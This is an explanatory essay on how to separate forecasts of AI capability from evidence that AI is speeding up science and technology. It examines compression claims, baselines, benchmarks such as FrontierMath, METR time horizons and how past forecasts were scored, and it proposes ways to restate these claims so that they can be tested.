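# How to tell forecasts of AI capability from evidence of faster technological progress

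## What the claims say, and the steps between an able AI and a new technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the thinking that research requires, and some of the people who build or study them predict that science and technology will speed up sharply as a result. Many of these forecasts are versions of the compression claim, that AI will bring many years' worth of progress in a few years. The claim is partly about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone tests it or sets it a task. It is also about the world outside the computer, where people have to check a discovery, build something from it and put it to use. Evidence about capability is plentiful, and people often present it as if it proved both parts of the claim.

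The best-known compression claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI-enabled biology and medicine would make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100. The 5 to 10 years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, and he sets a high bar for it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition. The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

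In January 2026 Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) again put it a year or two away, provided that models kept improving with added computing power as they had for a decade. By his account, the period his prediction covers had not begun by the middle of 2026. On that schedule, it would end between 2032 and 2038. The absence of a century's worth of progress in biology in 2026 therefore does not refute his prediction.

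Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up rests on the history of biology. Perhaps one major discovery a year, often a broad tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries come, because the same few people tend to make them and many came later than they could have. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes in general. Many of these discoveries are independent, so a large number of able researchers could pursue them at once. He stops near tenfold because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and he is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one. Amodei calls the figure a guess, which is fair, because CRISPR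 was picked in hindsight as a lead that paid off, and his argument leaves out any equally promising leads that went nowhere.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse use growth rates to reach a similar number for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from models becoming cheaper to run at a given level of ability and a factor of 2.5 from more computing hardware. While AI contributes little, its faster growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research thinking as all human researchers together, which they think likely within two decades, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

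They then work out how much research effort would have to grow to produce "a century in a decade". Progress rises more slowly than effort, because discoveries get harder as the easier ones are made and because researchers who work in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, total effort has to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, which is nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario it rises fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in all. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the scenario exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand, and they conclude that a century in a decade is more likely than not. The weak point is the allowance for experiments, which is an assumption. Economists' models of bottlenecks (steps that limit the pace of a whole process however fast the others become)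 give reasons to think it could be far too small.

Both forecasts are conditional on AI that can stand in for human researchers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's could come true while Amodei's failed, because theirs averages over all fields. They write that a century's worth of development could arrive with no progress in medicine at all, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced far enough, and they expect smaller gains in drug development.

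In November 2026 Amodei made a bolder claim in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). Doctors and drug makers objected within days. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that Karl Lauterbach, a German politician and former health minister, called the timeline impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, gathered more replies. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that biology is still largely unmapped and that getting proof from randomised trials in people takes longest. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal impossible within ten years, but said in the same message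 that he was very optimistic about what AI can do for health.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, chose replies he agreed with, and most of them are a sentence or two on social media. But they share the objection that scientists lack data on how living bodies work and that testing a treatment in people takes years. Someone can hold this view while thinking highly of AI. In 2024 Amodei named the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who had raised a broader form of the objection. Other economists, including Daron Acemoglu, doubt that AI will soon improve enough of the economy's tasks to matter much. Amodei doesn't say that the progress has already come. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him conceding that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises", and after the share offering Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical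 Progress in 10?* (2026) quoted him as saying "all we have are early results".

AI capability, by contrast, is hard to dispute by December 2026. The strongest models prove theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and they do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei wrote in June that four years earlier, models could hardly write one sensible line of code. They now write most of the software at the leading AI developers, and he described similar gains in biology, physics and law. Progress has not slowed since. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. People can still dispute whether any model meets every part of Amodei's definition, but it would be hard to argue that the models are too weak to help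 a scientist.

### Six links from capability to technology

The chain from an able AI to a new technology has six links: capability, adoption, faster tasks, intermediate output, a validated result and technology in use. Adoption means people with a real problem start using the system on it. Intermediate output is whatever they make on the way to a result, such as code, hypotheses, candidate molecules or draft papers. A result is validated once proof, replication, trial or use confirms it, and it becomes technology in use when people rely on it as a product, treatment or method.

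Suppose an AI system can predict which small molecules will bind to a protein that seems to drive a chronic kidney disease. Its makers test it on molecules that chemists have already measured, and it is nearly always right. This shows only that the system is capable. Progress toward a new drug could still stop here if drug companies keep their data in a form the system cannot read, or if their chemists do not trust its predictions.

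Suppose one company does adopt it, and its chemists now take a week to choose which molecules to make instead of six months. Open Magazine reports a similar claim by Amodei about real laboratories. He says researchers in drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trial management now do some of their work with Claude in a fraction of the time it took a few years ago. Amodei has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells Claude. Also, saving time on one task may not shorten the whole project. If the chemists' laboratory can make only fifty molecules a month, choosing molecules faster will leave more of them waiting to be made.

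The laboratory tests the queued molecules, and one binds to the protein in a dish, as the system predicted. The company now has a candidate drug. This is an intermediate output, because the goal is to save patients' kidneys. The candidate may be toxic in rats, or the protein may be a by-product of the disease and not a cause, in which case binding to it would not treat the disease, however accurately the system predicted the binding.

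Human trials come next, and only about one in ten of the drugs that enter them succeeds. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains that better prediction would not remove the wait for results, because every drug must show a benefit on an endpoint (the outcome that a trial measures), and in chronic disease the endpoints that matter, such as organ failure or death, take years to appear. Rich Law, one of the critics Marcus quotes, says a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic.

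Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect a small effect. Drugs that work very well move faster, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. He has in mind about a year per drug from start to finish, with many drugs in progress at once. His argument is sound for the size of a trial, since a strong effect shows up in fewer patients, but it applies less to the length of a trial when the disease is slow. The vaccine trials could count infections within months because the virus was spreading fast. A trial for a disease that destroys the kidneys over ten years can't get results that early unless doctors find an earlier sign that reliably stands in for the later harm. Amodei hopes that AI will supply better cell and animal models for this purpose. He also grants, in a footnote on ageing,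 that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

If the drug passes, a regulator still has to approve it, a factory has to make it and doctors have to prescribe it. Many technologies that work go unused, but Amodei thinks medicine does unusually well at this stage, since drugs that get through development generally reach patients.

The chain is much shorter in some fields. A mathematical proof requires no patients or cell cultures, and it is validated once other mathematicians or a proof-checking program confirm it. This is one reason a speed-up in mathematics may not carry over to medicine.

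### Delivered progress, the baseline and the counterfactual

Delivered progress is new knowledge or technology that someone has checked and others can use, beyond what would have arrived anyway. The kidney drug counts as checked and usable once its trial succeeds. Showing that it would not have arrived anyway requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without AI.

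Enthusiasts on social media skipped this comparison when they held up a cancer vaccine as proof that AI now discovers such vaccines. Transformer, a publication about AI, found that the vaccine had entered its first human trials in September 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the laboratory work had begun years earlier. Older, narrower software may have helped, but chatbots released after the trials began cannot have discovered the vaccine.

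Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so people usually estimate it from the baseline rate, the pace at which a field advanced before AI could have affected it. The two differ if that pace would have changed without AI. OpenAI, for instance, writes that biomedical discovery is slowing and that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. If that trend would have continued, a fixed budget would buy half as many new drugs per year after nine years. If AI brought the cost in the ninth year down to half of what it would otherwise have been, the yearly count of new drugs would stay the same. A comparison with the baseline would then show no effect, even though half of the drugs approved that year would exist only because of AI. The baseline can also make AI's effect look too large. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, it is almost 50% larger after a decade, and some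 of any speed-up may be due to the extra people.

The two forecasts also use different baselines. Amodei's 50 to 100 years refer to the progress human biologists would have made in that time, so if biology was going to slow down, his century contains less progress than the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse project the past century's pace forward unchanged. Any estimate of how many years of progress were compressed into a decade depends on which baseline it uses.

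A forecast of capability can therefore be right while a claim about progress is wrong. A 2024 prediction that AI would soon write most of the code at the leading AI companies was correct. But concluding from it that new medicines would by now be arriving several times faster assumed that every later step would also succeed, and even Amodei speaks only of early results.

A tool with modest abilities can also speed up a field. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cannot plan an experiment or read a paper, and Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. But it has given biologists more than 200 million predicted structures, and they can often look up a structure that would have taken months of laboratory work twenty years ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the predictions in some ways match millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. That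 comparison overstates the gain, because no one would have worked out 200 million structures by hand, and only the smaller number that researchers needed saved them any work. Still, the gain is real, and it did not require powerful AI. The COVID-19 vaccines did not require it either. Measured only by the years from first design to approval, vaccine development accelerated enormously in 2020, when no AI system could have done a biologist's job.

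## Restating a claim so that it can be tested

If people can choose how to measure a compression claim afterwards, their choice can change the result. For example, someone who counted the diseases that gained a vaccine, instead of the years each vaccine took, might find little sign of a speed-up in 2020. To prevent this, someone has to settle seven things in advance: the field, the unit of progress, the baseline rate, the compression factor, the start date, the deadline and the judge. The compression factor is the years of progress at the earlier pace divided by the calendar years taken, so 50 years of progress in 5 is a factor of 10.

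### What a vague claim leaves open

"AI will make science ten times faster" specifies only the size of the speedup. "Science" is far too broad a field, so in 2035 one person could cite mathematics to show that the claim came true and another could cite oncology to show that it failed.

Papers are the easiest unit to count, but they are a poor measure of discovery. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but warns against reading this as a doubling of discoveries. The reason, as Blekhman explains in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is that AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge. Amodei uses a better unit, major biological discoveries, which he puts at one a year, so a tenfold acceleration would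 mean ten a year. But people often recognise a discovery as major only years later, so a five-year test may end too soon to count them all. The unit should also match the stage of research that the claim is about. Someone who promises cures should count treatments that have passed their trials, not candidate molecules.

The baseline can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the unit. Gurobi is a commercial program that solves planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. According to its maker's figures, which METR collected, four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 made it about 1.4 times as fast on fixed hardware. Ten years at that pace would make it 2.3 times as fast. METR also quotes Grace, who wrote in 2013 that some algorithms of this kind had roughly doubled in speed each year. If next year's release were 2.3 times as fast as this year's, that would be ten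 years of progress at the recent rate but little more than one year at the older rate.

Some claims don't include a speedup factor. Blekhman quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, as saying that AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science", and it's hard to think of a result that would refute this. A claim with two ranges is also imprecise. Amodei's 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years could mean a factor of 5 (50 years in 10) or 20 (100 years in 5), although he makes clear elsewhere that he has at least 10 in mind.

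Amodei's start date is harder to identify because his period begins only when powerful AI arrives. Nobody can say that the period is over without knowing when it began. A calendar date or a threshold that outsiders can check avoids this problem. The deadline then has to leave time for the slowest step in the process. For example, a test of whether drug development sped up within three years would mostly cover drugs that were already in trials.

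Even a count of solved mathematical problems depends on who decides what is solved. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, which he last revised in December 2025. By August 2026, METR knew of solutions to two more of them and to half of a third, but Green had not yet marked any of these as solved, so his count for the year was still zero.

### What a factor of 10 requires

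For a series that counts results, a factor of 10 means ten times as many results a year. A series that improves by a percentage compounds. If a technology improves by 20% a year, it becomes 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as good in ten years. To make ten years of progress in one, it would have to become 6.2 times as good within that year. Multiplying the 20% by ten gives only a threefold improvement, less than half of what the claim requires. In general, if a series multiplies by g each year, a compression factor of f requires it to multiply by g^f a year.

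The table applies this to the invented technology and to four real series. The cancer figures come from Amodei, and those for the other real series come from METR.

| Series | Earlier pace | Ten years' progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on Green's list | just under 2 a year | 18 or 19 |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year | about 500 points |
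| Speed of the Gurobi solver, 2022 to 2025 | 1.087-fold a year | 2.3-fold |
| A technology that improves by a fifth each year | 1.2-fold a year | 6.2-fold |
| Death rate from cancer | falls about 2% a year | falls 18% |

Some series cannot sustain a tenfold increase in rate for long. Mathematicians solved 13 of the problems on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, which left about 88. At ten times that rate, or 18 to 19 problems a year, they would finish the list in under five years.

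The same arithmetic can show whether a forecast is consistent with itself. Amodei argues that cancer death rates are falling fast enough to eliminate most cancer this century, and a hundred years at 2% a year would cut the rate by 87%. But he also thinks that reductions of 95% or more are possible within his 5 to 10 years. At the present pace, a 95% cut would take about 148 years, so on this measure he is forecasting progress 15 to 30 times faster for cancer, well above the tenfold speedup he argues for in biology generally.

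### A jump or a change of pace

A field can gain several years' worth of progress at once and then return to its old speed. Suppose two fields each produce two results a year. In the first, a new tool lets researchers solve ten old problems in one year on top of their usual two, after which they return to two a year. In the second, researchers start producing twelve results a year and keep it up. After one year, each field has twelve new results, which is six years' worth of progress at the old rate, or a factor of 6. After five years, the first field has 20 results, which is ten years' worth of progress and a factor of 2. The second has 60, and its factor is still 6. A one-time jump worth J years of progress gives a factor of 1 + J/T when measured over T years, so the factor falls towards 1 as T grows.

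Protein structure prediction had a jump of this kind. In a contest called CASP, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the contest's history in *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*, a talk at CBMM, a research centre at MIT. From 2006 to 2016, the winners' accuracy stayed around 40 out of 100. AlphaFold brought a large leap in 2018 and a larger one in 2020, when its error fell below the width of an atom and the organisers declared the problem essentially solved. Extending the line from 2018 to 2020 would soon have predicted scores above 100, which are impossible. A jump in one series can still change the pace of another. Better structures may lead to more new drugs every year, but testing that would require counting the drugs.

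A burst of solutions in mathematics was harder to classify when it began. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, reported in early February that since Christmas AI had helped to solve 11 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, who had checked some of the solutions, called the problems "lowest hanging fruit" with fairly simple proofs. That would fit a one-time clearing of easy problems, after which the count drops back. But later in 2026 AI also helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the century. If each new model can solve problems that the last one could not, the jumps may come often enough to amount to a change of pace. One year of results isn't enough to tell which is happening, so a testable claim should include a predicted rate near the end of the period as well as the total.

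### How people arrive at "equivalent years"

Some claims express an AI system's output as the time people would have needed to produce it. The figure comes from dividing the output by the old yearly rate, multiplying it by the time each item used to take, or asking users for an estimate. It depends heavily on these inputs.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They do not show how they calculated this, but two of their numbers give about that figure. Computational searches had helped to find 28,000 new materials in the previous decade, or 2,800 a year, and 2.2 million divided by 2,800 is 786. Counting only the 380,000 crystals that they consider most stable gives 136 years.

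Both figures measure intermediate output, because the crystals are predictions of what a laboratory could make. Outside laboratories had already made 736 of them, which is good evidence that the predictions are accurate. But those teams worked independently of GNoME, so they would have made these materials without it. Their work also doesn't show whether the remaining crystals are new and useful. 404 Media reported that researchers who had examined a subset had not yet found any "strikingly novel compounds".

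Hassabis has compared AlphaFold's predictions to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", the University of Cambridge reported. The figure is the number of structures multiplied by the time needed to determine each one. According to VentureBeat, DeepMind assumed that one structure can take a whole PhD, and 200 million structures at five years each make a billion years. Fortune (2020) cited a University of Toronto estimate of about 12 months per structure, which would reduce the total to 200 million years. In a later article, Google DeepMind (2025) put the figure at "hundreds of millions of years".

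All of these are years of one person's work, but a compression factor must be calculated from years of the whole field's work. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) recount in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that biologists worked out about 150,000 structures in 30 to 40 years, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 a year. At that rate, the field would take about 40,000 to 53,000 years to work out 200 million structures. This is about twenty thousand times less than a billion years for the same output, because thousands of people work on structures at the same time. Even the smaller figure counts predictions, so it belongs at the intermediate-output link, although CASP had shown that the method was accurate. The two million researchers who use AlphaFold are better evidence that the predictions became a technology in use.

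Kosmos, a system from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, searches the literature and analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, then writes up its findings. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced that it could do six months of research in a day. They had asked seven scientists who tried it how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions, and the average answer was 6.14 months. They call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks. One uses three findings that repeated work people had already done. Each had taken those people about four months, though perhaps not full time.

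The other check, set out in the technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), was a tally of tasks. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers, which would take a person 375 hours at 15 minutes each, and performs 166 data analyses, which would take 332 hours at two hours each. The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work. This measures how much Kosmos did, but a scientist who knew the field might have reached the same finding after reading fifty papers.

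The estimates also leave out the time people spend preparing the data and checking the reports. A typical report makes 75 to 100 claims. When outside scientists checked a sample of statements, they found 79.4% accurate overall, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results. The six months are best read as a measure of faster reading and analysis. Doing six months of work in a day would make those tasks about 180 times faster, but the experiments that produced the dataset take as long as before.

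Blekhman lists the Kosmos and AlphaFold figures with Amodei's forecast as examples of the same kind of promise. Only Amodei's forecast is about the pace of a whole field, though the figures may well leave readers with the same impression.

### One claim rewritten

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for AI and science, told a conference in February 2026 that if AI could fit the next 25 years of science into five, people would have the science and technology of 2050 in 2030. Buntz reported the remark, and OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* describes the same goal as an ambition. Weil gave a factor of 5 and a deadline, and his dates imply a start in January 2026. He didn't specify the field, the unit of progress, the baseline or who would judge the result. He had left the job by June, when his *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026) appeared, so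 the test should not rely on him or his old department to score it.

Weil supported his claim with the Erdős problems, so mathematics is a fair field to choose, and Green's list has a baseline from before the claim. At 13 solutions in seven years, the old pace would produce about 9 in five years and 46 in twenty-five. The claim then becomes:

> Between 1 January 2026 and 31 December 2030, people or AI systems will solve at least 46 of the problems open on Green's December 2025 list, at least 18 of them in 2029 or 2030. A problem counts when Green marks it as solved.

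The condition on the last two years guards against a jump. It is strict because the easiest problems will probably be solved first. Anyone who finds it too strict can lower the threshold of 18 now, but not in 2030. If the claim fails, the total can still be used to measure the rate of progress. For example, 25 solutions would be about 13 years of progress in five years, a factor of 2.7.

Weil's claim also covered technology, which Green's list can't be used to test. One could add the death rate from cancer, which would have to fall by about 40% by the end of 2030 to show 25 years of progress. On the present trend, it would fall by about 10%.

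## What forecasts, test scores and single breakthroughs can show

Nobody can check a claim about 2030 until then, so people argue about compression claims using AI systems' test scores, the record of earlier forecasts, and single discoveries credited to AI. This evidence shows a lot about AI capability but much less about the later steps between capability and faster technological progress.

### Test scores

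A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, in November 2024. The leading models solved less than 2% of its 300 problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 harder problems in July 2025. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically after several weeks of research, and gave each one an answer a computer could check.

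The best score on the new tier was about 5% at first. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, or about 42 of the 43 problems left after Epoch removed some faulty ones. It also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the top to distinguish strong models. This is a very large gain in capability in fourteen months, but solving the problems added nothing to mathematics, because the people who wrote them already knew the answers.

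A high score may not show how a model reached it, either. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Scores can also depend on the test set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different connection to the model, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

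A benchmark like FrontierMath covers only the first of the six links from capability to technology. Its makers have chosen the problem, written down what the model needs to know and arranged the marking, whereas a scientist has to do all of this herself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

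### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks it uses the average time of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

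Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is exactly one half. It measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people, and the system itself usually finishes several times faster. The chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

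Many jobs need reliability far above 50%. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%. On the same curve, its horizon at 98% would be about half a minute, though this figure is only an illustration because METR has too few tasks to measure reliability that high. METR (2026) says in a note on the method's limits that some tasks are not worth automating below 98% reliability, particularly when the output is hard to check.

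*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first paper on the measure (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR's older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the new test includes much longer ones. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish some tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

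A doubling every 3.6 months is about 1.9 times as fast as a doubling every seven months, so the compression factor for time horizons is about 2, even though horizons grow tenfold in a year. A horizon ten times as long also doesn't make research ten times as fast. To work out the speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work by hand. Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

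The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with different treatments of the times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

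It is harder to know how far the trend extends beyond software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Models have become much better at using computers since then, but a horizon measured on software tasks is still weak evidence of how well they would do laboratory work in biology. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can mark answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models in them.

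A choice of research direction is much harder to score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a lower level.

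The gap may be larger still in everyday use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. By his figures, the horizon in real work at 80% reliability was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capabilities and because staff sometimes set tasks that no one could do. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of more than 30.

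### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. The table groups some of the results by the subject of each question.

| Question | Asks about | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Capability | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
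| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Capability | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Capability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Adoption | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
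| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | The wider economy | None (most forecasters) | None |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

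Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, is one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

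Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so the results favour his side of the debate. Other evidence suggests that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI checked a separate survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Superforecasters also do better when the questions are not all about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters did about as well as the experts on them.

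### Whether forecasts of progress are too low as well

If people underestimated what AI could do, they may also be underestimating what it will do for science. Todd says his own forecasts were wrong because he placed them about halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he didn't see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who based a forecast of scientific progress on the same mistakes should expect that progress sooner.

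When a forecast of AI capability moves earlier, how far the forecast of new technology moves depends on the steps between them. Suppose that in 2025 someone expected AI to be able to run a drug research project by 2032, and expected more new medicines eight years later, in 2040. If such AI now looks likely in 2028, the expected date for the medicines moves to 2036. The eight years of laboratory work, trials and approval remain unless there is separate evidence that AI will shorten them.

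In mathematics, better test scores did lead to new results. Todd had thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas might be large, but it turned out to be small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about mathematics, but that does not refute the objection he and others have raised to Amodei's promises about disease. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly, for example, could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still doubted those promises.

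The table gives some reason to think that forecasting errors shrink along the chain from capability to use to economic effect. FrontierMath scores reached almost three times Todd's forecast, the use of AI at work was about 1.4 times what most people expected, and most forecasters were right about the economy. If they underestimated capability but not its economic effect, they may have overestimated how much a given level of capability would affect the economy, at least in the short run. This is weak evidence, because many optimists did not expect a visible effect by 2026 either. Todd favours revenue as a measure because it is the hardest to game, and companies have a reason not to pay for something useless. But a drug company pays for its AI subscription years before it learns whether the resulting molecule works, so that revenue doesn't show whether AI has helped produce a working drug.

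Forecasts of technological progress, such as how many new drugs will pass their trials by a given year, have to be scored against actual results to find out whether they are too low. Many of them can't be scored yet because their deadlines are still years away.

### What a single breakthrough proves

One example proves that something is possible. By solving an important open problem, AI showed that it can do more than repeat known mathematics. But one success is very weak evidence of how often AI succeeds.

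Suppose one company's system solves 20 of the 25 open problems it tries, and another's solves 20 out of 20,000. Both companies can announce 20 solutions, and if they don't publish their failures, outsiders can't tell the two systems apart. If the second company tries 40,000 similar problems next year, it will probably announce about 40 solutions even if its system has not improved. The success rate also depends on which problems a system tries, so if it solves the easiest ones first, its rate will fall once they run out.

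It helps to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the program Lean checks the proofs. A correct answer is therefore a new result as well as evidence of capability. In September, henry reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68, though it had nearly finished the fourth tier of FrontierMath. That 3% probably understates its ability on open problems in general, because earlier AI systems had already solved some of the easier ones.

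A 3% success rate may be excellent or useless, depending on how much time and money it takes to check each attempt. If a computer can check proofs quickly and cheaply, a mathematician can ignore about 32 failures for every success. In biology, where each idea might take months of laboratory work to test, that many failures could use up a laboratory's budget for years.

### Five questions about an announced discovery

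The same concerns lead to a checklist for any discovery that someone credits to AI:

- Is it correct? Mathematicians or a proof-checking program can confirm a proof, while a biological finding needs an experiment and preferably a replication.
- Is it new? Someone has to search the literature and ask the specialists, who may know of unpublished work.
- Is it important? The best evidence is that other people use it or had been trying to find it.
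- Is it due to the AI? People may have chosen the problem, suggested the approach or picked the one good answer out of many.
- Out of how many attempts? The count should include the failures and any earlier searches that nobody announced.

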